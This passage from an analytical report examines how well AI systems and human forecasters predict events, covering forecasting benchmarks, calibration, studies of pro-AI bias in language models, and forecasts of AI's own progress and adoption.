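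Dominus also tested whether the difficulty of the questions had affected the superforecasters' lead over the market, measuring difficulty by how close each market price was to 0% or 100%. Adjusting for it barely changed the lead, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. This answers part of the objection to the old baseline, but it can't show how well the same people would forecast now.

Comparing the published index across dates is misleading, however. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported the superforecasters ahead on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The formula includes the market's average error on all questions, and the index fell because that error had risen by more than a third.

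Cassi's system and the superforecasters also forecast over different periods. Cassi's entry has the date 10 May 2026 in its name, and it passed the superforecasters on 29 June, at the end of the institute's 50-day wait for new entries. So when the institute announced parity on 16 July, none of the entry's scored forecasts could have covered more than 67 days, while the superforecasters' scored questions could run for two years. Subtracting the market's error allows for long-range questions being harder, but it doesn't show whether Cassi's system would keep its lead on them.

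### Fresh human forecasts at Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids an old baseline by recruiting people again each season. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters and a large field of AI bots answer the same new questions. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it together, which also addresses Good Judgment's point about teamwork. Metaculus hides their answers from the bots. It picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, to avoid choosing bots that were merely lucky in the comparison. It then combines each team's forecasts.

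The score is 100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros), where each p is the probability that a team gave to the outcome that occurred. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts the average score back into a ratio of probabilities.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the outcome, relative to the professionals' |
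|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero | 99.7% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the last gap, so the season provides almost no evidence that either team was better. The bots lagged clearly until mid-2025 and had nearly caught up by the next comparison, in early 2026, so there was no steady trend. The interval also became much narrower, although the number of questions stayed about the same, which suggests that the two teams' forecasts were becoming more similar.

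The best individual professionals still lead, with nine of the ten beating every bot in the spring and four doing so in the summer. The result also applies more to specialised systems than to general assistants. Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the best of Metaculus's own bots, which combine a standard model with a news search and a short prompt, finished 18th of 173 in the spring. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. Alexander estimates that general assistants are about six months behind the specialised systems.

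Metaculus also holds an open contest, the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the competing companies, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't match the best human forecasters. AI systems took the top two places at the end of the season, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%.

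The result with fresh human forecasts and open discussion is much the same as on ForecastBench. Good Judgment had praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and cited the professionals' large lead there, but that lead had disappeared by the spring.

### Few calibration figures

None of these scores measures calibration on its own, and fewer figures do. When Metaculus applied a statistical correction to bots' yes-or-no forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores improved by 0.016, which is large compared with the 0.02 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters that autumn. The correction could help only if the bots' probabilities were off, so those bots were not well calibrated. The figure doesn't show whether they were too confident or too cautious, and newer bots may differ.

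Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on prediction market questions, reports small calibration errors for many models. But a large share of its questions are about sports, where models can learn from hundreds of similar past matches and results are known within days. A model can therefore have a small average error on the benchmark even if it is badly calibrated on technology questions.

Suppose a model gives 100 events a 30% chance each, and 80 are sports results and 20 are technology milestones. If 24 of the sports results happen, the model is perfectly calibrated on sports. If only three of the milestones happen, its technology forecasts were twice the actual rate, which looks like hype bias. But 27 of the 100 events happened, so the overall calibration error is only three percentage points. Scoring the technology questions separately would reveal the gap, though 20 questions are too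 few to rule out bad luck.

### Asking for a date

FOReCAst, a 2025 benchmark, includes timeframe questions, which ask when something will happen, alongside yes-or-no questions and questions about quantities. Models also state their confidence in each answer. As in CUSP, the test on scientific results, 70% confidence in "March 2027" means little without a rule for how close to the actual date an answer must be to count as correct.

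SocietyBench (2026) measures the error in days, so it needs no cut-off. Its questions disguise names and shift dates, which makes it harder for a model to recall the real event. Shifting every date in a timeline by the same amount leaves the intervals unchanged, so a forecast that is 40 days late is still 40 days late.

An error in days is hard to interpret without knowing how far away the event was, though. An error of 30 days is poor for an event six weeks away but remarkable for one ten years away. Long-range questions can also dominate the average. If a model misses ten events by 10 days each and an eleventh by 1,000 days, its mean error is 100 days, which is far from any of its actual errors. For adoption milestones, a tester could divide each error by the time between the forecast and the event, or report short and long horizons separately.

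Question writers can disguise an election by replacing the candidates' names and keeping the polling figures. Disguising a technology is harder because removing the product's name leaves little except a series of sales figures. Fake dates have the same problem. Predicting from those figures would be a fair test of extrapolation, but people who ask an assistant about electric cars expect it to use what it knows about charging, fuel prices and regulation.

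Any score measured in days also has to leave out events that haven't happened, which causes the same truncation as in CUSP. The problem is smaller for benchmarks on elections or court rulings, because most of those events follow a timetable, while household ownership of a product does not.

### From two months to ten years

The pages describing ForecastBench and FutureEval give 14 sample questions in total. Most concern economic data, conflict, sports, health or the weather. Only two are about sales of a product (Tesla's quarterly car deliveries and Airbus's monthly aircraft deliveries), and neither is about how many people use something. The samples weren't chosen at random, but adoption is evidently a small part of each test. The spring FutureEval questions opened from January and were settled by May, so the longest forecast covered less than five months.

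ForecastBench includes questions with longer horizons, but its scores so far depend mainly on the short ones. Of the 90 market questions the superforecasters answered in 2024, 57 had been settled two years later. The settled questions aren't a random sample, because some, such as the one about a human on Mars by 2030, can be settled early only if the answer is yes. This creates the bias that Lehmann described.

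Forecasting a few months ahead requires the latest figures and a sense of how much they usually change. Over ten years, the growth rate matters far more, and a short test barely measures whether a forecaster has it right. Suppose 10% of households own a product. One forecaster expects the odds of ownership (owners divided by non-owners) to grow by 20% a year, and another expects 30%.

| | Odds grow 20% a year | Odds grow 30% a year |
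|---|---|---|
| Ownership after two months | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| After one year | 11.8% | 12.6% |
| After five years | 21.7% | 29.2% |
| Half of households own one | after 12.1 years | after 8.4 years |

The two forecasts put the milestone nearly four years apart, but after two months they differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, too little for any household survey to detect. Both forecasters would get full marks on a yes-or-no question about whether ownership has risen, like many of ForecastBench's dataset questions.

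Habits that help in short tournaments could hurt over longer periods. Wilson reports that two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament ended in no. Metaculus's prompt for its own bots includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice over eight weeks, but applied over ten years to a technology that doubles every two or three, it would produce the same error as the flat projections for solar power. These tournaments give builders an incentive to favor the status quo, but no one seems to have tested whether their systems are biased toward it on long-range questions.

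Past human forecasts provide little guidance on how quickly accuracy declines over longer time horizons. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for a track record of forecasts ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, because many were too vague to judge and the information needed to check others was hard to find.

Adoption forecasts are also often conditional. For example, a government may want to know how many heat pumps people will buy if it pays a subsidy. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

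### Three forecasts for 2040

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a question much closer to long-range adoption. Philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, asked how likely it was that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. A system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording.

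The agreement suggests that the answers aren't random, but the three forecasters could all be wrong in the same direction. They can read the same articles about failed cold vaccines, and the two AI systems may have similar underlying models. They may also share a way of reasoning. FutureSearch's explanation lists requirements that must all be met, including a treatment that works, approval and mass production by 2040, and people willing to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. For example, four independent steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of about 6%. If success at one step makes the others much more likely, as it might with a very effective spray, the true probability could be several times higher.

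The outcome won't show much about calibration either. If colds don't halve, FutureSearch's Brier score will be 0.005 and Preseen's 0.008, which would be excellent scores even if the right probability had been 25%. If colds do halve, both scores will be terrible, although events given a 7% chance should sometimes happen. Checking calibration at this level would take about 100 separate questions with similar forecasts. About seven should come true, though chance could produce anything from two to twelve. Such a set wouldn't give informative results until the late 2030s. The question about colds may never be resolved, because the United States doesn't routinely measure how many people catch them, a problem also noted in the output of FutureSearch's system.

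The same two systems also estimated the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's estimate was 1%, and Preseen's was more than twice as high, at 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, concluded that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He may be right, but no one has yet measured the limits of what they can forecast well.

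## Whether models favour fashionable technology

Tournament scores average over many subjects, so they can hide a tendency to overrate whatever technology the press is excited about. AI is the obvious technology to test, because the web is full of enthusiasm for it and some of the numbers can be checked against official records. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports three experiments on 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked without web search, and mostly without step-by-step reasoning.

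### AI in lists of advice

In the first experiment, researchers asked each model 100 questions, 25 each on investment, study, careers and startups. A typical one was "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" None of the questions mentioned AI. The models had to return exactly five answers, best first, and the researchers counted the lists that contained terms such as "machine learning".

| Subject | Lists that include AI | Average rank when included |
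|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investment | 41% | 1.32 |
| All | 75% | 1.23 |

The share of lists with AI ranged from 57% for Granite 4.1 to 86% for Gemma 4.

Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias because no correct list exists to compare the answers with. AI may well have been the best thing to study in 2026. The wording probably matters too, since every question asks for the top, best or most promising current options. The team cites an anonymous paper, still under review, which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. The counting rule also raises the total, because ten of the 25 startup questions ask for software ideas, and one "AI-powered" bookkeeping tool among the five answers is enough for the response to count.

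### Salaries and degrees

In the other two experiments, the models' answers can be checked against recorded figures. For salaries, Trabelsi and colleagues used applications for H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled foreign workers. AI jobs may pay more because they are in expensive states or rich industries, so the team matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 non-AI jobs by year, occupation, state, industry and official wage level. The models estimated each job's yearly salary from its title, occupation, city and industry.

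The models' estimates were on average 11.0% too high for AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. All 11 models overestimated more for AI jobs, with gaps ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

A follow-up used 495 matched pairs and combined each job title with each set of job details. Switching to the AI title while keeping the details the same raised the salary estimate by 10.2%. The recorded salaries in these pairs differed by only about 2.7%, so most of the increase was excess. Other differences between the titles, such as implied seniority, may have contributed, because the swap replaced the whole title.

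The benchmark may understate pay for AI skills. The paper's appendix describes the recorded figure as the "prevailing wage", which under US visa rules is a local standard for the occupation that employers must at least match. If the analysis used that figure, it missed any premium employers pay for AI skills, and a model that correctly allowed for that premium would look biased.

The third experiment doesn't have this problem. US colleges report how many degrees and certificates each programme awards in a year. Trabelsi and colleagues compared 304 yearly records of AI programmes with 304 of other computing programmes, such as computer science and information technology. They matched the records on year, type of award, region, the college's size and whether it was public or private. They also matched on whether the programme had a figure for the previous year and roughly how large it was.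 The models received the previous year's figure and estimated the current one. Of the three tasks, this is the most like an adoption forecast, because the models estimate the next point in a series.

The score adds one to both the estimate and the actual number before comparing them, because 209 of the 608 actual numbers were zero. The resulting ratio of estimate to actual number was 28% higher for AI programmes (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). It was 39% higher when they were compared with computer science alone, though that comparison used only 84 records. In small programmes, such percentages can reflect a difference of less than one degree. For example, if two programmes awarded no degrees, average estimates of 1.56 for one and 1 for the other would produce the 28% gap.

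Part of the excess seems to come from new programmes. A degree takes years to produce its first graduates, and AI programmes are newer than most. Among programmes with a figure for the previous year, the gap was 15% rather than 28%, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The models may have taken the opening of an AI programme as a sign that students were already completing it.

The result also varies more than the one for salaries. The gap was 54% in 2024 but 18% in 2022 and 8% in 2023, and neither earlier figure is statistically significant. Across models, it ranged from 7% for Qwen3.6-27B to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5, and for five of the 11 models it could be due to chance.

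These experiments show inflated estimates of present and recent quantities for one technology. They don't measure dates, but a model that starts from too high a level can predict a milestone too early. If a model overstates current use by 28% but has the growth rate right, its date would be about eight and a half months too early for a technology that doubles every two years, and more than three and a half years too early for one that grows 7% a year. A model can also overestimate current use and underestimate growth, so these results don't contradict the late dates for research advances in CUSP.

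### Other technologies in fashion

If models overrate whatever is fashionable, other fashionable technologies should show the same pattern. No one seems to have repeated the salary or degree test for hydrogen, quantum computing or virtual reality. The closest studies measure choices instead of estimates, and their results don't all agree.

Some evidence suggests that models favour cryptocurrency as well as AI. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Study* (2026) gave 36 models open-ended scenarios that required them to choose a form of money. Bitcoin was the top choice in 48.3% of 9,072 answers, and no model chose ordinary currency most often. But the scenarios cast the model as an autonomous economic agent, for which digital money is a natural choice, and the institute works on Bitcoin policy. The share also ranged from 18.3% for GPT-5.2 to 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, which is too wide a spread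 to describe as a common tendency of language models.

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven leading models to choose between pairs of business strategies. The models nearly always recommended using technology to assist workers ("augmentation") over using it to replace them ("automation"), and no change of prompt shifted GPT-5's answer by as much as 2%. "Augmentation" is the more fashionable word, so favouring what is fashionable might lead a model to forecast too little automation.

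Programming tools allow a more direct test, because a model has to choose tools when it writes software. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models tasks that didn't specify a tool. The models chose well-established libraries (packages of ready-made code) over alternatives whose popularity was rising faster. They used NumPy, a long-standing library for numerical work, in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. For projects where speed was essential, they chose Python, a slow but popular language, 58% of the time and never chose Rust, which is newer and faster. If a model's forecasts showed the same preference, they would have a stasis bias.

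Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested Anthropic's programming agent with three newer Claude models, which behaved differently. To manage a web page's state, the agent chose the newer tool Zustand 57 times out of 88 and never chose Redux, which has a large share of the market. It chose the newer testing tool Vitest 101 times and the established Jest seven times. Amplifying, the research firm that published the test, adds that newer models tended to pick newer tools. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the change may not be a trend, and the newer tools may simply be better. Still, whether models favour newer or established tools could change from one generation to the next, even within one field.

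Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best tools for each project, but the rankings poorly predicted which tools the same models used when writing code. A bias in a model's advice may therefore not carry over to its other answers, including its forecasts. Testing whether a model predicts adoption too early requires asking it for dates.

The stock market offers another check, since technology shares are fashionable too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models equally strong invented arguments for buying and selling shares in each of 427 large US companies. Only one model, DeepSeek-V3, made its most consistent choices in the technology sector, and the score doesn't show whether it was consistently buying or selling. When one argument relied on a recent price trend continuing and the other on its reversing, the models chose reversal more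 often, clearly so in four of the six. A simple preference for trends would produce the opposite result, although share prices reverse for reasons that don't apply to household ownership.

### What news does to a forecast

Trabelsi and colleagues tested models without access to news, but many assistants now search the web before they answer. Current articles could correct an outdated starting level or add more hype. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, measured the effect of news on models' answers to yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. They collected about 10,000 questions from January to July 2025, discarded trivial and private ones, and drew 25 on each of six subjects. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question twice, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts from before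 the question's creation date. The researchers removed later articles that the date filter had missed.

The table averages the four models' results. Lower is better for the Brier score and the calibration error (ECE).

| Subject | Correct, without → with news | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 52% → 59% | 0.318 → 0.240 | 0.328 → 0.253 |
| Finance | 47% → 59% | 0.313 → 0.285 | 0.268 → 0.235 |
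| Politics | 67% → 68% | 0.270 → 0.265 | 0.283 → 0.255 |
| Geopolitics | 85% → 80% | 0.245 → 0.263 | 0.255 → 0.328 |
| Technology | 68% → 58% | 0.295 → 0.320 | 0.330 → 0.398 |
| Entertainment | 63% → 49% | 0.270 → 0.310 | 0.210 → 0.303 |

News made the technology forecasts worse for three of the four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 68% correct to 52%, DeepSeek-R1 from 64% to 48%, and GPT-4.1 from 72% to 64%. GPT-5 stayed at 68% and its Brier score improved slightly, from 0.24 to 0.23. Calibration error rose for all four. Even without news, the average Brier score on technology was worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

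The evidence for these differences is weak. The ten-point fall in technology is a difference of ten answers out of 100, and those 100 answers come from four models answering the same 25 questions. With only 25 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose answers fell evenly into five bins would show a calibration error of about 0.15 by chance.

Some of the Brier scores also can't be right. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news but scored 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.34. The scoring may sometimes have treated a model's confidence in "no" as its probability of "yes". The percentages of correct answers are safer evidence.

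Karkar and Chopra trace some of the errors to overweighting recent headlines. One question, from 11 June 2025, was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, the model lacked the current level and gave a 34% chance, on the assumption that the index was probably below 6,000. Given news that the index had just returned to about 6,000 and that some strategists had raised their year-end targets to 6,050, the model raised its forecast to 54%, but the index was not above 6,050 on 13 June.

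A simple calculation suggests that 54% was too high, although one miss doesn't prove it. The index had to rise by about 0.8% in two trading days. If it typically moves by 1% a day in either direction, the chance of ending at least that much higher is a little under 30%. The news gave the model a better starting point, but its forecast got worse, partly because it used year-end targets as support for a rise within two days. A model could make the same mistake with adoption if it treated a carmaker's plans for 2035 as evidence about next year's sales.

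In another case, a model's estimated chance that tariffs on China would pass 150% by the end of June rose from 12% to 42% after it read speculative headlines. The paper describes this as a switch from no to yes, but its log shows that the model answered no both times. News can also make a model misread the question. One model correctly took MATS for an academic programme, then decided after reading news extracts that it was the Mid-America Trucking Show. A model forecasting adoption could similarly mistake an article about "electrified" cars, which include hybrids, for one about fully electric cars.

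None of this establishes that models are biased towards hyped technology. Karkar and Chopra don't report whether the additional wrong answers on technology questions were mostly "yes", and models that search for news do well in the newer tournaments.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues may help explain when news does harm. They gave each model arguments that were mostly or entirely against its earlier choice to buy or sell a share. The models almost always reversed the choice when every argument opposed it, but did so much less often when a minority supported it. Articles based on press releases about a new technology also often give only one side.

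### Where a lean towards hype could come from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes of the pro-AI bias but test none. One is that models copy enthusiastic text. Language models are sensitive to how often things appear in their training data, which the conceptual paper *Mean Articulation Machines* treats as the source of both their strengths and their failures. Text missing from the training data may matter as much. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that US-trained models made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms and attributed this to uneven training data. Published predictions of when new technologies will arrive have a similar gap, since they mostly leave out pessimists.

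An earlier version of the study by Trabelsi and colleagues has some evidence that the amount of text matters more than its enthusiasm. It compared 12 models' internal numerical representations of the names of academic fields with those of phrases such as "The leading academic discipline". "Artificial Intelligence" was closer to these phrases than any of the 13 other fields. It was also the closest to phrases like "The most disappointing academic discipline", so the association isn't simply with praise. However, this similarity is a loose measure, and some terms are close to many phrases for purely geometric reasons.

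How widely people use a tool can't fully explain Claude Code's choices. It hardly ever chose Redux or Jest, though both are common in existing software. Recent articles recommending their newer rivals might have had more influence than the older code, but Ong and Vikati say they can't separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data.

A second possibility is that the models' answers accurately reflect a fast-growing field. This could explain the advice lists, and perhaps part of the salary gap if employers pay AI specialists above the prevailing wage. It doesn't explain the degree estimates, which exceeded the recorded numbers by more for AI than for similar programmes. That gap was largest for 2024, but it should have been largest for 2022 if a model trained on text from 2026 had projected the field's later growth back onto earlier years.

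The third possible explanation is the later training in which developers reward answers that people rate highly. Raters may prefer ambitious, upbeat suggestions, which would move AI up a list of startup ideas. This training is a less obvious reason for an inflated count of degrees, because the prompt was for a single number and contained no hint of what the user hoped to hear. But a model that learned to favour AI when giving advice could still do so when making estimates.

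The earlier version seemed to support this explanation. It found a much larger salary gap in proprietary models (10.3 points) than in open-weight ones (4.2 points), and developers might tune the two groups differently. With the newer set of models, the averages are about 7.0 and 7.8 points, so the difference has disappeared.

Copying seems the most likely main cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. A researcher could test it by putting the same questions to models before and after the later training. If the lean appeared only afterwards, the raters' preferences would be the better explanation. Another test would be to compare models trained only on text up to a given year. Copying would be hard to doubt if the 2017 version put blockchain at the top of its lists and the 2021 version put the metaverse there.

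## Forecasts of AI's own progress and uptake

Most recorded forecasts of AI have been too low or too late, and AI is probably the technology whose forecasts people have recorded and checked most closely. By contrast, language models overestimate AI salaries and degree counts. People made nearly all of the recorded forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. The forecasts also mix two subjects, what AI systems can do and how much people use them.

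### Exams, benchmarks and longer tasks

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and clearly beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. The most striking miss was on whether AI would reach a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

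The same people overestimated improvements in climate technology. A general reluctance to forecast change therefore can't explain their errors on AI.

Forecasts from a survey at the end of 2024 were much more accurate. The newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

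| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI counts Cybench as the only real miss. It also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it made that judgment before a correction raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. Some respondents had more information than others, because OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%.

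The forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. But the half with longer timelines predicted the benchmark results just as well, so enthusiasm about AI doesn't explain the group's accuracy. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, finished third despite overestimating nearly every benchmark score, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

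Experts were further off when they later answered a similar question. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 AI researchers, economists and policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reports having forecast in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers had forecast the 2025 figure almost exactly, eight months before Todd's forecast.

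AI also progressed faster than the panel expected on the length of tasks it can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time. It measures length by the hours a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, against 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

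Some forecasts of AI progress were too slow, but *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within three years, was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, twelve months of predicted progress would take sixteen months.

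Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the benchmarks themselves overstate AI's abilities. Naam compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with data on work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than the tasks models managed at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. Some of that gap may arise because the work employees hand over is messier than a benchmark task. But a forecaster can predict a benchmark perfectly and still be far too early about when AI will do the work it represents.

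### A Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians had solved one before 2026. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve another that year. Alexander doesn't name the forecasters or quote the exact question, so readers can't tell from this account what would have counted as a solution.

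Other forecasts from before the event have a clearer record:

- According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had a median date of about 2054.
- The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving one by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.
- Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people had forecast.
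- Traders on Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* gave 27% for a market that closes at the end of 2027, although its title says 2028.

These are forecasts of different events. LEAP's wording counts a proof in which AI was a major helper. Metaculus requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Publication can come long after the proof, so the 2035 date may partly reflect the time needed for peer review.

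The 5% forecast implied faster progress than it appears to. If the chance is the same every month, 5% over the remaining half of a year is about 10% a year, which puts the median date around 2033. The LEAP experts' forecast of 60% by 2040 is equivalent to about 6% a year, and for an easier milestone. The summer forecasters therefore expected much faster progress than the experts did, but their forecast was still far too low.

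On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that an internal system produced the proof, and the company released a version that a computer can check. OpenAI's staff had not foreseen the result either. A week earlier, after rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, they had set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

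A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's Claude model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day. Days before, the central estimate on Metaculus had been 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. The Metaculus estimate had still been in the 2040s in July, and the 2035 figure was probably somewhat out of date because many users don't return to revise their forecasts.

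Forecasters were less wrong about whether humans or AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem than about the date. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the first question to Metaculus users, and at one point 230 of them gave AI a 38% chance. If a forecaster is calibrated, events given that chance happen about 38% of the time.

### Language models on the same questions

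Nobody appears to have published a comparison of language models with LEAP panellists, or any other expert panel, on questions about AI. Alexander's 5% covers AI systems as well as people, which suggests that the AI systems' forecasts were no bolder than the people's, but the separate forecasts would be needed to say more.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes an anecdotal example, an answer in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If the monthly chance were constant and the median date were 2035, as the crowd forecast, the chance for the same 40 days would be about 0.8%, which is some sixteen times Claude's figure and above its 0.5% threshold.

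Mowshowitz thinks the biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved in the next six weeks unless something has happened. The answer is therefore a poor test of foresight, though it is a reasonable warning about confidence. It is also only one answer, and the inflated salary and degree estimates point in the opposite direction.

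A proper comparison would be easy to do because LEAP's questions have fixed wording and the panel is due to run until 2028. A researcher could put each new question to several models on the day the panel receives it, and score the models and the panel later. The researcher would have to give the models current figures. METR's best task length doubled in less than three weeks while the panel was answering, so a model relying on the previous year's training data would start from a figure that was far too low. The researcher would also have to keep the panel's published forecasts away from the models.

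Wilson found that AI systems now forecast short-run questions about as well as professional forecasters. It is doubtful that this skill carries over to forecasting AI itself, since superforecasters' general skill hasn't carried over well either. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI specialists have predicted AI's course better than superforecasters have.

### Use at work and revenue

The mathematical results above did not depend on anyone adopting the technology, and the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was not on sale. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that forecasts of AI's economic effects are always joint forecasts of how capable the systems become and how widely they spread. To separate the two, they asked for forecasts under three scenarios for 2030 and told respondents that the scenarios described what AI systems could do,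 even if regulation or habit delayed their use.

The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. Yet the median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-term projections. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the economists expected growth of 3.5%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how a given level of AI capability would affect it, and much less because they disagreed about how capable AI would become.

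The median expert in LEAP forecast that generative AI would assist about 4% of US working hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 10%. Todd puts the actual figure for the end of 2025 at 5.7%.

The experts' error of 1.7 percentage points is substantial when converted to a date. Their figures double between 2025 and 2027, and steady growth between those figures would reach 5.7% at about the end of 2026. Their signed error at that level was therefore about plus one year, a stasis bias, on a forecast made only months ahead.

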